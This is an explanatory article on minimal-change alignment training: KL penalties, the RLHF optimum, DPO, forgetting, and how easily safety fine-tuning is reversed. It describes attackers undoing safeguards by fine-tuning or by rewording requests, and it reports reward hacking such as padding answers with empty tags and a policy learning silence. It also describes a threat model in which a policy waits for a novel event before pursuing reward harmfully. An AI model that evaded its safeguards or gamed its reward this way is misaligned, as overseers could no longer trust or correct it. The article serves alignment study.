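# Minimal-Change Alignment Training: What It Preserves and How Easily It Is Undone

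## What it means to change a pretrained model as little as possible

Minimal-change alignment training is a family of methods that shape a language model's behaviour while changing the already trained model as little as possible. It includes most common alignment methods. Developers may reduce the reward as the model drifts from its starting point, include a comparison with an earlier copy of the model in the training loss, or freeze nearly all of the network and train a small addition. They do this mainly to protect abilities that were expensive to train. But these methods have also raised the suspicion that, because they change so little, the model may remain close to its old behaviour and a little more training may bring that behaviour back.

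A language model is a network of numerical weights, usually billions of them, that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until these predictions fit an enormous body of text. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, has learned grammar, facts and code, but it only continues text. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a base model asked for the capital of France might produce more questions, about Germany and Italy, instead of an answer.

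Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and train the model to predict them token by token. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a separate reward model to those comparisons. The language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. On-policy training means training on answers the current model generated.

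The reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized against it without limit ends up producing bad text that scores well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from it. According to Lambert, the reference is most often the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, and sometimes an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint, so staying close to it does not always mean staying close to the pretrained model.

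### The principle and two claims about it

Changing a pretrained model as little as possible means choosing, among the models that show the wanted behaviour, the one closest to the original. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that designers of training methods should explicitly minimise KL divergence from the base model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

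The advice makes most sense if the base model already has the abilities that matter and post-training only draws them out, which Lambert calls the elicitation theory. The split of compute between pretraining and post-training once fitted this theory well. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, took about 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Post-training has grown much larger since then, and Lambert now expects the theory to hold only for lighter post-training recipes.

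People claim that small changes to a pretrained model preserve what it could already do, but also that later training easily undoes them. Few people dispute the fragility. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, starts from the premise that further fine-tuning often undoes alignment from SFT and RLHF. The cause is much less clear. The behaviour may be fragile because training changed the model so little, or any trained behaviour may give way to later training in the opposite direction, since subtracting a large update restores the old weights just as completely as subtracting a small one. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to take models that behave alike but whose weights have moved different distances from the pretrained model, and give them all the same further training.

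### Four meanings of "small"

Both claims also depend on what "small" refers to, and researchers use the word for at least four things.

In the most literal sense, a minimal change is a small difference in weights. One can measure it by the length of the difference between the old and new weights, or by the number of weights that changed. A separate measure is the rank of the change. Weights are arranged in large matrices, and the rank of a change to a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) caps that number in advance.

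An update can change few of a model's weights and still have nearly full rank, meaning that it uses almost every direction the weight matrices allow. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001. Yet in the four models whose updates were checked for rank, the updates had on average more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

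Two models have similar outputs if they give similar probabilities to the same answers, even if their weights differ. KL divergence is the usual measure.

The remaining meaning, preservation of internal mechanisms, is the hardest to measure. A model might keep its internal representation of which requests are harmful, and its ability to write the harmful answer, while training alters only the step that selects a refusal. No single number captures this, so researchers have to probe the network's internal signals or intervene on them, and what they find in one model may not hold in another. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the idea that safety training changes behaviour but leaves much of the underlying machinery alone as a hypothesis tied to particular models and interventions. This hypothesis is closely related to shallow alignment, the idea that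 training mainly alters the first few tokens of an answer.

Small changes to a network's weights can add up to a large change in its output, as a toy example shows. Suppose the last step of a network multiplies each of 10,000 internal signals by its own weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum s into a probability of refusal by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose also that every signal equals 1 when the request is harmful. To move the model from mostly complying with harmful requests (a refusal probability of 0.2) to mostly refusing them (0.9), training has to raise s from −1.39 to 2.20, or by about 3.6. It can do so by raising each weight by 0.00036, which is less than 2% of a weight's typical size if that size is 0.02.

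If half of the weights instead rise by 0.00036 and the other half fall by the same amount, the update has the same length as before, but the output does not change. We can infer little about the effect of a weight change from its size without knowing its direction.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, on top of a frozen model with about 7 billion weights. The model's score on a set of school-level word problems rose from 76% to 91%. A table in the same paper uses a baseline from earlier work that puts the untrained model at 88%, so the size of that gain depends on how the starting point is tested. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the score still rose from 40.3 to 50.1. The 13 numbers scale fixed patterns spread through the weight matrices, so training changes far more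 than 13 weights, but it can move them in only a small number of directions.

### KL divergence and the refusal example

For two distributions P and Q over the same set of answers, the KL divergence of P from Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all answers y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. The order matters, because the distribution that comes first decides how much each answer counts. Reverse KL puts the trained model first and so averages over the trained model's outputs. Forward KL puts the reference first and averages over the reference's outputs.

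Take one harmful request and sort all possible answers into refusals and compliant answers. The reference model refuses with probability 0.2 and complies with probability 0.8. After safety training the model refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. Then

reverse KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15 nats

forward KL = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = −0.301 + 1.664 ≈ 1.36 nats

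The two figures are close here, which hides how differently the two directions behave. More extreme probabilities bring it out:

| Reference refuses | Trained model refuses | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.999 | 1.60 | 5.03 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 5.89 | 2.29 |

Forward KL penalizes the trained model for rarely doing what the reference often did. As compliance falls towards zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL never exceeds ln 5, about 1.61. Reverse KL penalizes the trained model for often doing what the reference almost never did, as in the bottom row. A model trained with a reverse KL penalty can therefore drop an old behavior completely and incur only a bounded penalty, provided that the replacement was already reasonably likely.

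RLHF normally uses reverse KL, with a coefficient, beta, that sets the weight of the penalty. Reverse KL is convenient because training already samples answers from the policy. For each sampled answer, developers subtract the log-probability under the reference from the log-probability under the policy, then average the results. The names can mislead because some writers, including Lambert in one chapter, describe SFT as minimising forward KL and reinforcement learning as minimising reverse KL. They are measuring the gap between the model and its training target, rather than between the model and the reference.

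Sorting responses only into refusals and compliant answers ignores differences of wording within each group, so the divergence between the full distributions is at least 1.15 nats and probably larger. Averaging over prompts, however, can hide a large change on a few of them. If harmful requests make up one prompt in a hundred and the models match on all the rest, the average reverse KL in this example is only about 0.011 nats, even though behaviour on the harmful requests has reversed.

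Unlike a distance, the KL divergence across several training stages can exceed the sum of the divergences for each stage. Suppose one stage raises the probability of refusal from 0.01 to 0.1, and the next, with a new reference, raises it from 0.1 to 0.5. The reverse KL is 0.14 nats for the first stage and 0.51 for the second, but 1.61 between the final model and the original. A developer who resets the reference at every stage can therefore stay close to each reference and still end up far from the pretrained model.

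### Measuring what is lost and what comes back

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities through later training. Shenfeld and colleagues measure it as a drop in scores on benchmarks unrelated to the new task. This measure is simple, but an average can hide many changes on individual questions. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) instead counts the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test both before and after training, but 12% of the questions flip from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. The question-by-question count gives 12% forgetting, which the paper's correction for lucky guesses lowers to about 10.7%.

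Even then, they caution, a model that no longer answers a question correctly may still have the knowledge, but the prompt no longer draws it out. Factual questions also measure only part of the damage. *CapTrack* (2026), which evaluated post-training more broadly, found the largest declines in robustness and default behaviours.

The alignment tax is the general ability a model loses specifically through alignment training. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives an early measurement, made by running the same tests with and without the alignment step, which was a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), argues that if an alignment technique lowers performance too much, developers may not adopt it and would have a reason to leave capable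 systems unaligned.

Measuring the effect of safety training requires a baseline. A model may answer badly in some language because of safety training or because it was always weak in that language. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) separates these two causes by comparison with an unaligned model. It also looks beyond reasoning scores to the usefulness of answers to harmless requests.

Reversal is the undoing of trained behaviour by later fine-tuning. To measure it, we compare the same behaviour before alignment training, after it, and after the later fine-tuning. If alignment training raises a model's probability of refusing from 0.2 to 0.9 and later fine-tuning lowers it to 0.3, the fine-tuning has undone six sevenths of the original gain. The rest of the model may not have returned to its state before alignment training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that models re-align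 faster when trained on the alignment data a second time, which suggests that some trace of the first training survives reversal.

Durability is resistance to reversal. Policy documents such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) use "tamper resistant" to mean much the same thing. A claim of durability means little unless it states the amount of further training, since a safeguard that survives 100 steps may fail at 1,000. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against malicious fine-tuning, points out that the attacker alone chooses the training budget, data, objective and optimiser. Durability is best plotted as a curve of behaviour against training effort. The test should also measure general ability, because a model that complies with every request but can no longer answer coherently poses a smaller threat.

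Someone who can only type prompts has to leave the model as it is and search for an input that it handles badly. In the example, a user might find a rewording that the model refuses only one time in ten, while it still refuses the original wording nine times in ten. Someone who can train the weights can change these probabilities by fine-tuning, and the original wording may then succeed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both routes. Users can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo its safety fine-tuning. As a middle option, some companies keep the weights but let customers supply training data through an interface. Resistance to one route is weak evidence of resistance to the other, so Ulurmak and Kurban ask that safety tests state what access the attacker has.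 *TamperBench* (2026), a suite of tests for safety after fine-tuning and tampering, cites several studies in which harmless fine-tuning data weakened a model's safeguards, so safeguards can weaken even without an attacker.

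## How the KL penalty holds a model near its reference, and where it fails

The RLHF objective combines the reward and the KL penalty in one formula. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, training maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, r(y) is the reward for answer y, and E is the average over answers sampled from the policy. Beta acts as an exchange rate between the two terms: at a beta of 0.5, each nat of divergence costs half a unit of reward.

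### The policy that maximises the objective

A neural network cannot represent every probability distribution over answers. If we ignore that limit for now, the objective has one exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

We multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z, and put the result into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel and leave

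J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*).

ln Z does not depend on the policy, so J is largest when the KL term is zero, that is, when π = π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the result this way. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reads the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as the evidence and π* as the posterior. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same formula.

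Suppose again that a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.2 and complies with probability 0.8, and that refusals earn a reward of 1 and compliant answers earn 0. At a beta of 0.5, the multiplier for refusals is exp(2), or about 7.39. Refusing gets a weight of 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48, complying keeps its weight of 0.8, and dividing by the total of 2.28 gives a refusal probability of about 0.65. At a beta of 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10), about 22,000, and the model almost never complies.

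| Beta | Refuses | Complies | Reverse KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 0.279 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 1.61 |

A strong penalty can make a policy that always refuses score lower than the untrained reference. At a beta of 0.5, always refusing would score 1 − 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.195, while the reference scores 0.2 and the optimal policy scores 0.41.

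The same beta also has different effects on different starting models. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% success rate requires a beta of about 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, but 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. He argues that developers should think in terms of the target rate, because a beta value means little by itself.

### What the formula implies for reversal

When we compare two answers, a and b, the normaliser Z drops out:

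ln(π*(a)/π*(b)) = ln(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

Training therefore shifts the log-odds between two answers by their difference in reward divided by beta. In the example with beta at 0.1, the log-odds of refusing rise by 10, from −1.39 to 8.61. Two answers with the same reward keep their old probability ratio. If every compliant answer scores 0, the optimal policy can still produce all the harmful answers the reference could, in the same relative proportions but with a much lower total probability.

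When rewards are bounded, the KL penalty keeps the probability of every answer the reference could give above zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and beta is 0.1, no answer's probability can fall by more than a factor of exp(10). Even without the penalty, these probabilities would stay above zero, because the output layer of a standard language model gives every token a positive probability.

Reversing the training takes more KL than the original training did, so the formula does not show that reversal must be easy. Moving from the reference to the optimum at beta 0.1 takes 1.61 nats. Moving back, with the trained model as the new reference, takes 6.39 nats, because a very rare answer has to become common again.

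How hard the training is to reverse in practice depends on the method. If someone runs reinforcement learning with the opposite reward and the same beta, the new optimum is exactly the original model, because the two shifts of 10 cancel. But the trained model complies only about once in 5,500 attempts, so the new training would rarely sample a compliant answer to reward.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by supplying the compliant answers. In the toy network from the previous section, where a sum s sets the probability of refusal, each compliant example pushes s in proportion to that probability, so the push is close to its maximum when the model almost always refuses. Shifting s by 10 there takes a change of only 0.001 in each of the 10,000 weights. A real network might need larger and more coordinated changes, or it might have lost the ability to write the harmful answer well.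 The formula describes outputs, and many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs, so we can't use it to work out how many examples or training steps a reversal needs.

### How the penalty entered language-model training

Korbak and colleagues trace the objective to work on sequence models by Jaques and colleagues, who called it "conservative fine-tuning" in 2017 and KL-control in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) combined it with human preferences in what became the usual RLHF method.

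The developers of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) found that its performance on public language benchmarks had fallen. Lambert describes their fix, an extra term in the objective that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text. The need for this term suggests that the KL penalty alone did not preserve every ability. One reason is that the penalty measures drift on the prompts used in training, but the model can also change on other inputs.

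In the same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tracked reward and KL through Anthropic's RLHF runs. For much of training, the gain in reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. The formula for the optimum gives the same relationship for small departures, with a gain of about σ × √(2 × KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the reference model's answers. It is less clear why the pattern holds over so much of a real run, and Korbak and colleagues list it among the regularities that their Bayesian account does not yet explain.

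Korbak and colleagues also give a reason for the penalty that applies even if the reward matches human preferences perfectly. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or shares it among several if they tie. A chatbot that gave the same top-scoring poem every time someone asked for a poem would lack variety, but this would not lower its reward. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward alone made text less fluent or less varied.

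### Limiting the damage from reward-model errors

Most explanations of the penalty start with the reward model's errors. Its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the kind of answers that people compared, and training then favours answers that the reward model overrates. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

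Over-optimisation of this kind differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning reward even on new prompts, but the reward no longer tracks what people want.

According to Cohen, Bengio and colleagues in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) built two reward functions to measure the effect. One represented the true goal, and the other was a simpler proxy that agreed closely with it on the base model's answers. They optimised the proxy, sometimes with a KL penalty, and measured the amount of optimisation by the policy's divergence from the base model. As the divergence grew, the true reward rose and then fell, following a roughly quadratic curve.

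Bai and colleagues looked for the same problem with human data. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the held-out one. Larger reward models were more robust.

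This test probably understates the problem. Both reward models were trained on the same pool of human judgements, so they would share any bias common to those judgements, such as a preference for flattery. A policy could exploit that bias without the two models' scores diverging.

These results support limiting the model's distance from the reference when the reward model is the weak point. But the safe distance varies with the reward model and the task, and neither experiment gives a value of beta to use elsewhere.

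### Large rewards at a tiny KL cost

The penalty protects against reward errors only if exploiting an error requires a large KL divergence from the reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this condition fails completely when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

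Suppose a policy copies the reference except once in 100,000 answers, when it gives an answer with a reward above one million. Its average reward rises by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the reference depends on how rare such answers are in the reference. If the reference has a light tail, with rewards above t occurring with probability exp(−t), the divergence is about 10 nats. If it has a heavy tail, with probability exp(−√t), the divergence is about 0.01 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can aim for still higher rewards and produce them proportionally less often, which brings the divergence as close to zero as we like while keeping the same gain in average reward.

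Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, any target average reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, that policy's answers may be no better than the reference's. They call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

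The outcome can be very different when the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality is unbounded above and also light-tailed, then the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They concede that independence probably does not hold in practice.

They then examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for the larger model, 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores, but found none that would raise the average reward much at a small KL divergence. Giving the best sequence 1% of the probability would have required a KL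 divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. In the heavy-tailed example, the reference gives the extreme answers with probability exp(−1000), so a policy that learns from its own samples would never encounter one unless smaller rewards led it there gradually. The problem cannot arise when rewards are bounded, as they are in the refusal example and with any checker that returns 0 or 1. For today's reward models, catastrophic Goodhart therefore looks like a real gap in the guarantee but a less likely cause of actual failures. Kwa and colleagues also conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does with imperfect rewards.

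Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence. For an order α greater than 1, it is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ P(y) × (P(y)/Q(y))^(α−1).

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio P/Q, while Rényi divergence averages a power of that ratio, so one answer with an enormous ratio can dominate the result even if it is rare. Rényi divergence becomes KL as its order α approaches 1. In the heavy-tailed example, the change has a KL of 0.01 nats, but its order-2 Rényi divergence is about 977 nats.

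Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the average proxy reward can rise, for a broad class of rewards that includes many heavy-tailed ones. This limit does not guarantee that the answers improve.

To test the idea, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards from a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger reward model. They made the training rewards artificially heavy-tailed by raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. Under the KL penalty, scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, those scores usually rose and levelled off.

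Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the original rewards were not heavy-tailed, so the experiment demonstrates a remedy for a problem they had to create. They also kept beta at 1 for every order of Rényi divergence. Because this divergence never decreases as the order rises, the higher-order penalties were at least as strong as the KL penalty for the same policy, and some of the added stability may have come from a stronger penalty.

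### Staying close to an imitator

Cohen and colleagues raise a different objection, which would apply even to a bounded reward. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model that predicts what people write. Developers want the policy to stay close to what people would actually do, which can differ from what the model predicts.

Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them takes it 1% of the time. The model imitates them very well, since the KL divergence of the people from the model is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes that action.

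The gap matters most in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and favours those with short programs. One hypothesis is that people will behave as they always have until some new kind of event occurs, and will then do whatever maximises the reward. Before the event, this makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that people will simply carry on as before, so past data can't distinguish the two. The predictor must give it some probability, and more if the event and the reward are simple to describe.

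A policy can exploit this by waiting for such an event and then maximising reward. The resulting KL divergence is at most about the length of the extra program, however many steps the behaviour lasts. More training data hardly helps, because the KL limit that would exclude such behaviour grows extremely slowly with the amount of data.

To test whether anything similar happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues had the base version of Mixtral, an open language model, play both teacher and student in a written conversation. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning to make the student's replies sound positive, as scored by a separate sentiment model. They capped the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation instead of using a penalty.

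The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its KL budget at the start to establish this silence, and continuing it added almost no further divergence. A language model judge preferred the original Mixtral to the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

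A KL budget of 10 nats allows large changes in behaviour. Making a behaviour certain when the reference shows it with probability p takes −ln p nats, so 10 nats is enough to make certain anything the reference does at least once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the model imitating them.

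They also found that longer conversations with the same total KL budget had at least as large a share of empty replies as shorter ones, even though the divergence per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to monitor the total KL over an answer instead of the average per token.

The experiment supports the claim that switching to simple behaviour can incur little KL penalty. It does not confirm the more alarming claim that the policy will wait for a new situation and then pursue reward in ways that harm people. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues judged the systems of the time too weak to show this, but today's models are far more capable. They proposed a more cautious reference that assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible hypothesis and requests human help when the hypotheses conflict. At the time, nobody knew how to compute a good approximation of it.

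### Why reasoning training dropped the penalty

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and scores each one relative to the group's average. GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but many developers removed it in 2025. Lambert names Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN among the projects that did.

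*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the KL penalty is unnecessary for training models to write long chains of reasoning. RLHF is supposed to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the initial model, but a model learning to reason at length may have to change a lot. The system therefore removes the penalty. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise.

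*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that the KL penalty keeps the policy where a learned reward model is reliable. A program that checks answers stays reliable as the policy drifts, so the penalty may only hinder training. Removing it also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

*DAPO* retains another restraint called clipping. Within one round of updates, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability more than 28% above, or lower it more than 20% below, its value under the policy that generated the answers. But that policy is updated as training proceeds, so clipping limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can move in total.

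We can't tell from the results how much dropping the penalty helped. *DAPO* raised the score on a mathematics competition from 30 with plain GRPO to 50, but it attributes the gain, step by step, to five other changes. The argument about checkable answers also covers only one purpose of the penalty. A perfect checker does not preserve variety, or abilities that the training problems never use. The argument also doesn't apply to most safety training, where no program can reliably decide whether an answer is harmful.

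Removing the penalty can also make training unstable. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, used GRPO to teach a small vision-language model to answer questions about distances and directions in videos. Training easily collapsed with beta at 0 but was stable with beta at just 0.0001. Liao and colleagues caution that this may be peculiar to their task.

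A penalty that small probably helped by steadying training. It cannot have kept the optimum near the reference, because by the formula above, a reward difference of 1 would shift the log-odds by 10,000. The penalty also did not prevent reward hacking. When Liao and colleagues added a reward for longer answers, the model earned it by adding empty tags.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar collapse in GRPO when the reward came only at the end of a task and the KL term was missing. But the model was learning from scratch, and the KL term measured drift from the recent policy that had generated the training answers. The result is evidence that penalizing drift can prevent collapse, but it has no bearing on whether drift should be measured from a pretrained model.

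When developers keep the penalty, how they calculate it affects what the model learns. GRPO usually adds up a separate penalty for each token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that this calculation ignores how choosing one token changes the divergence at later tokens, so training does not quite follow the objective at the start of this section.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) identifies another side effect of the KL penalty, in a setting where the model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Changing the whole chain of reasoning is penalised at every token, while changing only the final answer is penalised at a few. The model can therefore earn the reward with the smallest penalty by leaving its reasoning mostly alone and making its final answers agree. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement, but it shows how a penalty on total change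 can favour change in one small part of an answer.

### What the penalty selects when answers are right or wrong

With rewards of 0 and 1, a policy that gives one correct answer every time and a policy that gives a thousand different correct answers both score 1. Dymetman shows that the KL penalty determines which of these policies is optimal. As beta shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference with all the wrong answers removed and the right ones left in their original proportions. Of all the policies that are always right, it is the closest to the reference. In the refusal example, the filtered model always refuses, words its refusals as the reference did, and has a KL divergence from the reference of ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

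This is the purest form of minimal change, but a real network may be unable to reach it. Language models choose one token at a time, which makes it very hard to satisfy some simple rules about whole answers while keeping the original proportions. Memorising a single correct answer is much easier. When beta is small, any gain in accuracy outweighs almost any loss of resemblance to the reference, so training may settle on a few memorised answers.

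Dymetman shows this with an example small enough to calculate exactly. Each answer has three tokens from a vocabulary of three and is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible answers are correct. The policy conditions each token only on the previous one, so it chooses the last token without access to the first. At a beta of 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three answers that repeat one token throughout. At 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. Other policies of the same type came much closer to the filtered model, but they were less accurate and the objective did not select them.

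Large language models can see the whole answer so far, so the example exaggerates their limitations. Dymetman presents collapse as a tendency, not a theorem. This tendency fits a pattern he cites from several studies of reasoning training, in which the trained model is more often right on a single attempt but sometimes solves fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. On this account, a weak KL penalty does little to protect variety, and removing it also removes the tie-breaker. Training on the model's own samples may still hold the model near its starting point without any explicit penalty.

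### What open recipes do in 2026

Whether developers use a KL penalty now depends mainly on the source of the reward. Lambert, writing in September 2026, reports that most RLHF implementations still penalise KL divergence from a reference model. Many published recipes for training reasoning models leave the penalty out, though he warns that a project may use a technique without mentioning it.

Reasoning research has not settled on one choice either. *Off-Context GRPO* (July 2026) keeps a KL penalty with the base model as the reference. *Target Policy Optimization* includes a KL term in its runs on school-level word problems, but the term's weight of 0.001 is too small to keep the optimum near the reference. A reported KL penalty may therefore really limit how far the model can move, or do little more than stabilise training.

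## DPO and the traces it leaves in the network

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the reward model, steady supply of new answers from the policy, or reinforcement learning loop that RLHF needs. It trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, where people or an AI judge preferred one answer in each pair. DPO still uses the reference model, but as part of the loss.

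### From the optimal policy to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the formula for the optimal RLHF policy, solved for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

Conversely, any policy π that gives positive probability to the same answers as the reference is the optimum for some reward, namely β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. The log-ratio term is the policy's implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely than under the reference and negative for answers it has made less likely.

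DPO then needs a link between rewards and human choices. It assumes that people prefer answer w to answer l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF developers also commonly use to fit reward models. When we put in the implicit reward, Z cancels again and leaves a margin,

m = β × [ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))],

and the DPO loss for the pair is −ln σ(m). Before training, the policy equals the reference, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of ln 2, or 0.693.

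If the data covered every possible answer and the Bradley–Terry model held, minimising the DPO loss would give the same policy as RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward. Real datasets usually have two answers per prompt, and the equivalence doesn't establish anything about the probabilities the policy gives to other answers.

### How loosely the loss holds the policy

Suppose the preferred answer has an initial probability of 0.020 and the rejected one 0.080, and training lowers these to 0.015 and 0.020. With a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × ln 0.75 = −0.029 and 0.1 × ln 0.25 = −0.139, so the margin is 0.110 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.640. The loss has improved although both answers have become less likely, and the 0.065 of probability they lost has gone to other answers.

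| | Preferred | Rejected | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.900 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.965 | 0.640 |
| Only the preferred answer rises | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.860 | 0.640 |

The last two rows have the same loss because the loss depends only on how the two ratios compare. In both rows, the model still gives the rejected answer more probability than the preferred one.

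Beta restrains the policy less than one might expect. If three in four people prefer answer w to answer l, the best-fitting implicit reward margin is ln 3. At a beta of 0.1, the policy's odds of w over l must then be 3^10, or about 59,000, times the reference model's odds. If everyone agrees, or if each pair appears once with a single label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is no finite optimum.

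In the DPO gradient, each pair pushes up ln π(w) − ln π(l) with strength β × σ(−m), where m is the pair's margin. The reference affects the strength of this push but not its direction. At the start of training, σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair whatever the reference is, and later, pairs with large margins push less. Nothing in the loss pulls the policy back towards the reference, although pairs with opposite labels can pull against each other. The KL penalty in RLHF, by contrast, acts on any answer the policy generates.

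### Where the lost probability goes

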